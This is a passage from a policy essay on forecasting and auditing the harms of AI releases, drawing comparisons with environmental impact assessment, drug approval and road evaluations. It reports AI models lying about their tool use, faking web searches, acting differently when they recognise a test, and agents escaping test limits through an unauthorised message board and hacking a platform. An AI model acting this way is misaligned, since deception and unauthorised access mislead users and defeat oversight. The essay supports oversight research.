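Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific dangerous answer, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled complete replies and checked them for a key term. There, the method was right 75 percent of the time about whether the most dangerous prompt would work in more than half of attempts. It also forecast fairly well when a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, though only on multiple-choice questions.

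Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. A developer with 1,000 tests and a billion expected uses would need to extrapolate by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the trend would continue that far, but checking would have taken millions to billions of prompts. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach once the obvious prompts fail.

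### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its pre-release tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's last reply, and have the new model write one instead. Another model then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

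forecast rate = replies with the misbehaviour ÷ replies checked

After the release, the researchers apply the same check to the new model's real conversations. They measure each error by dividing the larger of the predicted and observed rates by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1. Buckley's audit of Australian impact statements used the inverse of this ratio.

The method is also harder for models to recognise as a test than ordinary tests are, which matters because models may behave differently when they recognise one. A detector based on GPT-5.2 recognised at least 98.9 percent of traditional tests but labelled only about 5 percent of real or replayed conversations as tests.

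OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models. Its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Most of the forecasts were retrospective, but those for GPT-5.4 were closer to a real test. OpenAI filed a first set before the model's release in March 2026. It then improved the method and filed new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

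The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content about violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
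| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the replay predicted that increase almost exactly, which is impressive. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The true rate was 21 times the forecast, so in 100 million replies OpenAI would have expected 1,700 cases and found about 35,000.

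Only five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, but all five were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. One of them was for emotional reliance, a problem OpenAI had linked to sycophancy after the GPT-4o update. A year later the company had a test for it but still underestimated it by a factor of three.

The 20 forecasts average 66 percent on Buckley's formula, compared with 44 percent for the Australian impact statements. But a new model resembles its predecessor much more than a new mine resembles an old one. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 would have scored 62 percent without any tests. In their own statistical comparison, Williams and colleagues also found that the forecasts had no overall advantage over that assumption.

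The replay did better on misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption of no change in eight of 11 cases. Over three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts. These cases matter most, but nobody knows before a release which ones they will be, so a developer who sees a large predicted change still has to decide whether to believe it.

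Most of the largest errors arose because the replay did not reproduce ChatGPT's working environment, especially its tools, closely enough. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of that environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5. This suggests that better engineering could remove much of the error, as better rock samples could in predictions for mines.

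Faults in the model that does the checking are harder to correct for. If that model fails to detect a type of harmful reply, it will miss it in both the forecast and the real conversations, so the two rates could agree perfectly while the harm continued.

OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The company therefore still relies on adversarial testing for rare and severe dangers.

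Replaying the work of AI agents is harder, and GPT-6.1's problems arose with agents. An agent may send messages or edit files, so running an unreleased one on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. Given enough background information, such as a copy of the original files, it imitated them so well that a model trying to pick out the real session did no better than chance. They tested this on work by OpenAI employees, so the result may not hold for customers who connect agents to unfamiliar systems.

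### What tests can measure and what depends on users

A rough way to think about the harm from one kind of failure is to multiply four quantities:

expected harm = number of uses × share of uses that carry the risk × chance that the model fails × harm per failure

Ordinary tests measure the third quantity. Replaying recent conversations also measures the second, as long as people keep using the model in the same way. Neither method can measure the harm that follows a failure, which depends on who reads the reply and what they do next.

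Suppose a model has 100 million conversations, one in 1,000 is about a personal crisis, and the model gives a dangerous reply in 1 percent of those. That makes 1,000 dangerous replies. If crisis conversations become five times as common, the model will give 5,000 dangerous replies, even though it has not changed and would get the same test results.

The four cases can be divided along these lines.

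| | What a test could measure | What depended on people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | Whether it could write convincing propaganda or spam | Which of these people would want, and how often |
| GPT-4o | How often it agreed with users when it shouldn't | How many users relied on it for personal advice |
| Grok | Whether it would undress someone in a photo | How many people would ask, and how widely they would share the results |
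| GPT-6.1 Astra | How often it acted without permission | Which systems users would have connected it to |

OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o update that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. So an accurate picture of how people used ChatGPT in 2024 would have understated the danger in 2025. A new model can also change usage itself, because people give it tasks that the old one couldn't do.

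In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 with recent OpenAI models. For ordinary chat, the old conversations predicted current misbehaviour surprisingly well. But in the six categories most closely tied to agents, which hardly anyone used in 2023, the prediction errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories.

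A developer can sometimes decide what safeguards a model needs without predicting what users will do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had suspected this earlier, and further tests supported it. The company's rules required stronger safeguards for any model with that ability, so it did not have to estimate how many criminals would try to use the model.

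Such a rule is harder to write for sycophancy. A reply that encourages quitting a job may be good advice for one person and disastrous for another, and the developer usually can't tell which of them is asking.

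## What can checking after deployment add?

A developer that can't predict how people will use a model can find out once they are using it. Environmental practitioners call this follow-up, which means monitoring the effects of a finished project, evaluating them against the forecast, and changing the project if necessary. A highway agency might count the dead toads beside its new bypass, find more than it predicted, and extend the fences that guide toads into the tunnels. The evaluation is an ex post audit, which compares what happened with what the assessment predicted or promised.

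Laws often require follow-up, but it seldom happens. In *Environmental Assessment (EA) Follow-up in Energy Infrastructures*, a master's thesis based partly on 22 interviews, Muspitasari (2024) studied the Netherlands, Iceland and Denmark. All three countries have rules on follow-up, but it was uncommon except for projects with large and very uncertain impacts or projects that researchers wanted to learn from. The thesis also cites a 2007 study of 376 projects that were legally required to do follow-up, of which only 16 percent had done it.

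Some of the reasons are practical. *EA follow-up* (Arts, 2024) lists missing data, a lack of money and staff, difficulty tracing effects to their causes, and the years that can pass between an assessment and the opening of the project. It also points to incentives, since developers gain nothing from follow-up and may be embarrassed by what it finds. An official who spent six years getting a bypass approved has little to gain from learning that it floods gardens, especially if the finding reopens the planning dispute.

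### Going back to England's roads

National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and main roads, is an exception. Since 2002 it has compared the results of its major road schemes with the forecasts after the roads opened. *Post Opening Project Evaluation of Major Schemes* (2019), published under the company's former name, Highways England, combines the results for 85 schemes that opened between 2002 and 2014. Evaluators rated 70 percent of the environmental effects "as expected" and 18 percent better than expected, leaving about 12 percent worse.

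The results vary a lot by topic. The table shows the percentage of schemes with each rating.

| Topic | Better than expected | As expected | Worse than expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenhouse gases | 58 | 11 | 32 |
| Noise | 34 | 54 | 11 |
| Local air quality | 35 | 56 | 9 |
| Landscape | 3 | 73 | 23 |
| Biodiversity | 9 | 83 | 8 |
| Water | 12 | 83 | 4 |

Forecasts of greenhouse gases depend on forecasts of traffic. Only 59 percent of the schemes carried traffic within 15 percent of the forecast, and most of the others carried less than expected. So "better than expected" often means that fewer drivers used the road, which lowers emissions but also weakens the economic case for building it. Across the programme, the time that drivers saved was worth about 30 percent less than forecast.

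The high scores for biodiversity and water may partly reflect easier tests. Evaluators can calculate emissions and compare the result with the forecast, but they judge wildlife largely from site visits and other people's surveys. A vague forecast can therefore pass, as many did in the older audits.

Even a routine programme has to limit what it measures. Under National Highways' *Major Enhancements evaluation approach* (2026), evaluators do no new noise surveys. They mainly check whether the number, speed and type of vehicles match the forecast, and they allow up to 25 percent more traffic than forecast before they treat the noise as worse than expected. That limit is reasonable, because 25 percent more traffic at the same speed adds only about one decibel (10 × log₁₀ 1.25 = 0.97). But because evaluators infer noise from traffic, they would probably miss an error in the noise model itself.

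The company also now visits only once, three years after a road opens, although trees planted to hide a road usually take about 15 years to mature. Landscape already has one of the worst results in the table. *National Highways failing nature*, by Transport Action Network, a group that campaigns against road building, describes the five-year evaluation of a scheme on the A11 in East Anglia. The evaluators rated the landscape worse than expected, warned that the planting might never work as intended, and found poor records of the promised mitigation.

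Has all this checking improved the forecasts? Highways England reported that cost forecasts had become more accurate over time, and forecasters now plan for a range of high and low traffic growth after the 2008 recession made many of their old numbers look silly. But ORR's *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance*, by the road regulator, found that ten of the 11 schemes under construction in March 2026 were over budget. Eight of the 11 smart motorways with new five-year evaluations were also not on track to deliver the promised value for money, though most of the evaluated schemes were at least partly meeting their environmental targets. (A smart motorway uses variable speed limits and sometimes turns the hard shoulder into a traffic lane.)

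The evaluations can also show how to improve roads that are already open. National Highways' *M25 junctions 23 to 27 all lane running five-year post-opening project evaluation* found that the environmental effects were as expected or better, but journeys had not become more reliable. After examining this and its other five-year evaluations of smart motorways, the company identified actions that could improve the motorways, including better algorithms for setting speed limits.

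But the feedback can be slow. That stretch of the M25 opened in 2014, the evaluators used traffic data from 2019, and the report's foreword is dated September 2023. The government published 16 smart motorway evaluations on February 5, 2026. If this report was one of them, as its subject and dates suggest, it was published more than two years after it was finished.

### Incident reports and audits for AI

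AI laws also require some checking after deployment, though hardly any of it compares results with forecasts.

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must monitor how it performs in use and report serious incidents to a national regulator, usually within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so these duties have produced little to study. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, but the Act does not require the Commission to publish the reports.

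California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. The office's first annual summary, with the companies' names removed, is due in 2027. Several of the law's incident categories apply only when someone has been hurt, so a near miss may not count.

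Near misses can teach lessons while doing little harm. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the British government in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate.

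Incident reports alone wouldn't show whether developers foresaw the harms. Ten serious incidents might be far more or far fewer than a developer predicted, and readers would also need to know how many people used the system. Regulators could fix much of this by adding two questions to the incident report form, asking what the developer wrote about the harm in the assessment and how likely the developer judged it to be.

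The Digital Services Act comes closer to an ex post audit. The largest platforms must pay an independent auditor every year to judge whether they complied with the Act, including its duty to assess risks. The first reports appeared in late 2024. A platform that gets less than a fully positive opinion has a month to set out how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. But the auditor judges whether the platform assessed its risks properly and acted on them, not whether last year's predictions came true.

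### Assessors inside the companies

Since October 2026, outside assessors have been working inside two leading AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories it set in advance, such as customer data and model design details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

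OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements are too new to judge by their results, but an earlier METR pilot gives some idea of what to expect. In the pilot, described in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. The companies made no redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

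The next big assessment went less smoothly. From August to October, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Readers can do little to narrow that range. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this report, the company could redact anything not already public, a much wider power than the one it announced in October.

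Reviewers with inside access can check a company's risk assessment against confidential data. A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), did this for part of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

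*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the discrepancy behind this. The public version said that AI had made Anthropic's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, which is trivially different from 2. But someone who read only the public version would have thought the company was surer of its answer than it was, and could not have noticed the discrepancy.

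So embedded assessors can test a company's statements about its present situation. None of the METR work described here scored forecasts made before a release, though assessors with this much access could easily score them if the company had written them down.

### Giving a forecast a score

Suppose the welfare office from the earlier example estimates the chances of three harms before it starts using its fraud-scoring system: 5 percent for a leak of claimants' data, 20 percent for a month-long backlog, and 60 percent for unfair treatment of seasonal workers. A year later, only the unfair treatment has happened.

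The standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score. The scorer counts a harm that occurred as 1 and a harm that did not as 0, takes the gap between that number and the forecast, squares it, and averages the squares:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The last column shows the scores of an assessor who gives every harm the same one in three chance.

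| Harm | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Squared error if the forecast were one third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data leak | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.111 |
| Backlog | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.111 |
| Unfair treatment | 0.60 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.444 |
| **Average** | | | **0.068** | **0.222** |

The office did much better than the lazy assessor, even though the lazy assessor had the unfair advantage of a number that matched how many harms would occur. If the data leak had been the only harm to occur, the office would have scored 0.434 and done much worse than the lazy assessor, because the score penalizes confident mistakes.

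The office was also lucky. Even if its three probabilities were exactly right, it should have expected a score of about 0.149, since a 60 percent forecast leaves a large error whichever way things turn out. Three forecasts can't separate skill from luck. If a regulator collected 100 forecasts of 5 percent from many organisations, about five of the harms should occur. Ten or more would occur less than 3 percent of the time if the forecasts were right, so a count that high would suggest the forecasters were too optimistic. (This assumes the harms are independent. A hundred offices using the same faulty model could all go wrong together.)

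An assessor gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability it actually believes. If the office believes a backlog has a 20 percent chance and reports 20 percent, its expected error is 0.16. If it reports 5 percent to look good, its expected error rises to 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05², or about 0.183. This won't keep a company honest if a forecast of 20 percent could lose it a contract or turn up in a lawsuit, while a bad score has no consequences. A regulator could add consequences, for instance by demanding more outside testing from developers with bad records.

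The method works poorly for very rare disasters. A company that says a catastrophe is impossible when its chance is 1 in 1,000 adds only about one millionth to its expected score. For harms that rare, companies would do better to forecast the rate of a more common failure that might lead to them, as OpenAI does when it predicts misbehaviour per 100,000 replies.

### What to write down first

These checks don't work if the organisation decides only afterwards what its forecast meant. Arts' principles for good follow-up include performance criteria that are clear, justified and defined in advance. For the welfare office's 60 percent forecast, the criteria might be as follows.

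| What to record | The office's entry |
| --- | --- |
| The harm | The office wrongly holds at least twice as large a share of seasonal workers' claims as of other people's claims. |
| The probability | 60 percent |
| The period | The first 12 months of use |
| The measurement | Staff from another department re-check 1,000 held claims chosen at random. |
| The conditions | The office handles up to 50,000 claims with the current model. |
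| The judge | An outside auditor, named before the system goes live |

The conditions attached to a forecast need to account for updates, because a system may change within weeks. It is better to score the forecast on the period before a major change, and require a new forecast for the period after it, than to let any update cancel the forecast. If any update cancelled it, a company could escape a bad score by updating its software.

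Assessors also need to account for safeguards in their forecasts. The office might forecast a 60 percent chance of unfair treatment without an extra check by a caseworker, and a 15 percent chance with it. It should record both numbers, and the auditor should later score the one that matches what the office did. Otherwise, if the check prevented unfair treatment, the 60 percent forecast would be counted as a false alarm.

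A forecast can look much more accurate on one measure than on another. Greener Highways' *Smart motorway CO2 emissions rise higher than predicted* reports that a section of the M3 produced 211,881 tonnes of carbon dioxide in its first year as a smart motorway, against a forecast of 196,660. The forecast for the total was about 7 percent too low. But drivers would have produced most of those emissions on the old road too, and the increase was nearly double the forecast. A company that could choose the measure afterwards would presumably report the total.

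### Four objections

The most serious objection to relying on checks after deployment is that some harms can't be reversed. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, learning that the safety forecast was wrong doesn't help the people who have already died. For such harms, follow-up can't replace a decision before release, but it can inform the next decision if developers also forecast the smaller failures that would probably come first. For example, a developer might put the chance of an agent escaping from a test at 1 percent and then see several escapes in a year. It should then stop trusting its other forecasts about containment. A limited trial, like Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot, also reveals some failures while fewer people are exposed to them.

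It is also hard to tell what caused a change, and for the English road schemes the answer depended heavily on the method. Using its older method, Highways England found that the schemes' safety benefits were worth 14 percent more than forecast. But collisions had been falling across Britain anyway. A newer method, which the company had tried on a smaller sample, estimates how many collisions would have occurred without the new road. By that method, the schemes in the sample prevented slightly fewer collisions than forecast on the improved stretches, and about 132 instead of the forecast 443 in the surrounding area.

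Software makes this problem easier in one respect, because an agency can choose at random which cases it is used on. A welfare office can process a random tenth of its claims without the scoring system and compare the two groups, whereas a highway agency can't build bypasses around a random half of England's towns. Planning the comparison from the start prevents anyone from picking a flattering one later. But such a comparison won't explain an individual case, such as a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. There, the auditor may have to assess the model's behavior, such as how often it gave dangerous replies to people in crisis, and leave a court to decide what caused the death.

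Companies also hold the data and can decide who sees it. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no powers that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, which address the worry about vetoes but not the point that a company can end access it grants voluntarily.

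Other people can't fully check the assessors either. When a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on the company's research, Anthropic refused. It said the missing material could help competitors, and accepted that leaving it out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

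The best reply, suggested by Byrne's request, is that evidence can be open to scrutiny without being public. A law could give regulators and their chosen auditors a right to the data, so that access no longer depended on the company's goodwill. A developer could file its forecasts with a regulator before release, and the auditor could later publish the forecasts' scores and describe anything left out. Publishing a Brier score would tell competitors very little about the evidence behind it.

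The last objection is that scoring would encourage vague forecasts, which are already common in impact statements and can't be scored. A regulator could remove this incentive by writing the questions itself and treating every vague or missing answer as a forecast of 50 percent, which always has an error of 0.25. An honest answer has an expected error of at most 0.25, and usually much less, so being vague would never improve the expected score.

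The regulator would need to choose the questions anyway, because a company that wrote its own could improve its score by adding easy ones. If the welfare office had added seven practically impossible harms and given each a probability of zero, its score would have improved from 0.068 to 0.020 without any better foresight.

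## When is the delay worth its cost?

Holding a system back for review also holds back whatever good it would do. If the welfare office's fraud-scoring system starts three months late, the office spends those months checking claims the old way. A review before release is worth that delay if

p × f × H > T × B + C

Here p is the chance that the system would cause a particular harm, f is the chance that the review finds and prevents it, and H is the loss prevented. On the other side, T is the delay in months, B is the benefit the system would bring each month, and C is the cost of the review itself.

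Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of causing $400 million of harm, and a review has a 40 percent chance of finding and preventing it. The review then saves 0.2 × 0.4 × $400 million, or $32 million on average. If the review takes three months and costs $2 million, and the system would bring in $10 million a month, the total cost is also $32 million, so the review breaks even.

Monitoring after release makes the review less valuable because it reduces the harm the review can prevent. If monitoring would limit the loss to $100 million, the review would save only $8 million and would have to take less than 18 days to be worth doing.

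| Change to the example | Review saves | Review costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | $32 million | $32 million |
| Monitoring would hold the loss to $100 million | $8 million | $32 million |
| The review takes one month | $32 million | $12 million |
| The review has a 10 percent chance of preventing the harm | $8 million | $32 million |
| The harm would cost $4 billion | $320 million | $32 million |

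For a real system, most of these numbers are guesses. The value of f depends on whether anyone looks for the harm. For GPT-4o's sycophancy, f was close to zero because none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Rare disasters are even harder to account for, because few developers could say whether the chance of one is 1 percent or 0.01 percent. With the same 40 percent chance of prevention, a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion loss adds $40 million to the value of a review, which is more than the whole risk in the example.

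The benefit of deploying sooner is easy to overstate, since it should include only the improvement over what people use in the meantime. If a new chatbot is worth $50 million a month to its users and the version they already have is worth $40 million a month, the new one adds $10 million a month.

A company's own calculation can also differ from society's. Suppose a two-month review costs $22 million and saves $32 million. If the company would pay only a quarter of the damage, the review saves it just $8 million, so it would rather skip a review that is worth doing. This is one reason to make review compulsory. The test also doesn't measure who gains and who suffers, and it can't assign a dollar value to objections of principle, such as the Participation Council's in Amsterdam.

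### Harm that nobody can undo

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that an owner could develop now or later. Developing a wilderness is permanent, but an owner who waits may learn what the wilderness is worth and can still develop it later. Waiting therefore has a value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

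In an invented example, a reservoir would bring a net gain of $100 million, unless the valley holds the last population of a rare fish, in which case it would bring a net loss of $150 million. There is a 30 percent chance that the fish lives there. A survey would establish whether it does, but would delay the project by a year, at a cost of $10 million.

| Choice | Calculation, in millions | Average result |
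| --- | --- | --- |
| Build now | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 | $25 million |
| Survey first, and build only if there are no fish | 0.7 × 100 − 10 | $60 million |
| Build now, if the agency could undo the damage and end up only $20 million worse off | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 | $64 million |

On average, waiting is better than building at once by $35 million, although building at once also looks acceptable. If the agency could repair a mistake cheaply, building first would be slightly better. These results don't depend on the agency disliking risk, since the table uses only averages.

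The delay is worth this much only because someone uses the year to survey the fish. If the staff instead spent it rewriting the document for a judge, the delay would still cost $10 million, but the agency would learn nothing more about the valley.

AI developers can reverse some releases more easily than others. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on the company's servers, but it could not have recalled the copies of GPT-2 that people had downloaded. So a developer has more reason to wait before offering a model for download. Even when a model runs on the company's servers, withdrawing it does not undo what users have already done on its advice.

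The OECD also notes that caution can itself cause irreversible harm. For example, a patient may die waiting for a drug, which is as great a loss as dying from its side effects.

### How much of the wait comes from review

Energy projects show how hard it is to measure T. *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*, an article in Resources for the Future's magazine, *Resources*, covers large American projects that finished environmental permitting between 2009 and 2023. For those that needed a full impact statement, the formal review took about 27 months for solar and 45 for wind. But after approval, 11 of 24 solar projects and six of 14 wind projects took more than four years to start producing power.

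A solar project that had an average review and then four years of delay would have spent 27 of those 75 months, or 36 percent, in formal review. Money problems and the wait for a grid connection probably explain some of the other 48 months. The magazine recommends that agencies record the causes of each delay. That would help a good deal, because the dates alone don't show what held a project up.

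The length of a review is also a poor measure of the delay it causes. If a solar farm needs 27 months for its review and 36 for its grid connection, and both can run at once, a faster review would not help it open any sooner. If the developer can't apply for the connection until the review ends, the review delays the opening by the full 27 months. Lenders may also refuse to commit money until an agency has approved the project, in which case the review indirectly causes some of the delay after approval.

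Lawsuits helped end three projects in the sample and seriously delayed six more. Among the projects that were not cancelled, however, those that opponents challenged took about as long after their review as the others did. This fits poorly with the 15-month gap Joule Post reported. With so few projects, one or two slow ones can change the average.

Only 5 percent of wind and solar projects from 2010 to 2021 needed a full environmental impact statement, and opponents challenged 1.5 percent in court, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *An “Abundance” of Questions*. The paper concludes that long environmental reviews play a fairly small part in holding back renewable energy.

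But developers move some projects to avoid review. Project Finance International's *Renewable developers feel impact of permitting woes* reports a survey by the firm Crux in which 80 percent of developers said they chose sites to avoid needing federal permits. All reported higher costs from federal permitting, and 58 percent put the increase at 6 to 10 percent of the project's total cost. Developers who want faster permits have some reason to overstate these figures. Still, the survey points to a cost that T leaves out, because a solar farm on a second-best site may open on time but produce less power for 30 years.

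Faster federal review would leave many other obstacles in place. Brookings' *Eight facts about permitting and the clean energy transition* lists community opposition and local rules among the main reasons developers gave for delays of six months or more. It also finds that most challenges to wind and solar projects are at the state or local level. Third Way's *Pathways to Accelerating Clean Energy*, which surveyed more than 200 practitioners, found that the causes of delay were more complicated than the usual emphasis on opposition suggests.

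A refusal also costs developers less when it comes early. EUCI's *Renewable energy projects are facing increased delays* cites a Berkeley survey in which developers lost more than $2 million on each cancelled solar project and $7.5 million on each cancelled wind project. A quick early check that rules out hopeless sites could save most of that money.

### Slow and hasty drug approval

Researchers have studied the harm from delay most closely in medicine. Before 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no binding time limit for reviewing a new drug. That year Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and, in return, set deadlines for its reviews. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues report in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times then fell from 24.2 months to 14.2. They attribute about two-thirds of the total fall between 1991 and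 2002 to the new law.

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster approvals saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. They call that figure an extreme upper bound because they attributed every such withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

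The comparison favours speed, but Philipson and colleagues derived the larger figure from money, not from a count of patients who survived. They estimated economic gains of $14 billion to $31 billion and converted them into years of life, apparently at $100,000 a year. Drug companies received $7 billion to $11 billion of those gains. The $7 billion to $20 billion that went to consumers converts to 70,000 to 200,000 years, which is still more than the estimated loss. That estimate leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

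Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that FDA reviewers approved an unusual number of drugs just before review deadlines, and that those drugs later had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records of the agency's advisory committees suggested that reviewers had rushed the last stage, when they should have been working out warning labels and plans for managing risks. But Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

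The finding is disputed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they describe as clear errors in the data and allowed for other factors that could explain the pattern, after which the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer statistically significant. The critics were not neutral, since Nardinelli was among the FDA officials who had disputed similar research before. Their result also doesn't prove that rushing is harmless, because safety withdrawals are so rare that even a real effect would be hard to detect. On balance, I think the drug evidence supports faster review when the agency also gets the staff to do it, but doesn't settle how much a hard deadline reduces safety.

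### AI launches that came late

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the models in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to their US launches. Regulation seemed to be the main cause in 56 of these 68 cases.

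Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, though the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study period, and regulators could not yet enforce them. So the study shows that regulation can delay AI, but it provides little evidence about the delay that required impact assessments would cause.

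Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best model available. The clearest exception is Claude 3 Opus, which ranked as the most capable model at the time. It reached the EU as a web app 71 days late, though programmers there could use it from the start. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

Competition law has caused longer waits. In June 2026, Apple had no date for bringing its new Siri to iPhones and iPads in the EU. It said this was because regulators had rejected all of its proposals under the Digital Markets Act, which is meant to keep large platforms open to competitors (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). When Google, Apple and Meta held back earlier products, many European policymakers suspected them of making a political point, according to the think tank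 CEPA. The companies said they were being prudent. Outsiders can't easily tell which it was, and GovAI also had to judge causes from public sources.

The direct cost of compliance seems small next to the cost of delay when a system earns a lot. The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, cites an estimate that compliance costs €29,300 a year for each high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, whose main duties the EU has postponed. A system that brings in $10 million a month would lose that much in a few hours of delay. For a small firm whose system earns €50,000 a year, compliance would take more than half of those earnings.

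Developers also delay models under their own rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, after the Hugging Face hack and the first signs of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI admitted to "great cost and delays" in its research. Its new monitoring also adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

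OpenAI also slowed the release of Astra, as TechSpot reported, but the model still came out in September. Nobody outside the company can calculate the delay, because OpenAI had not announced an earlier date. The delay from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to assess, because users had to wait roughly a month longer for a newer model, until GPT-6.2 came out.

### Short-lived models and large audiences

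Critics of long reviews point to how quickly developers replace their models. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and added two more models, Sol and Luna, the same month. A typical environmental impact statement takes more than two years, and a review that took that long would describe a model that hardly anyone still used.

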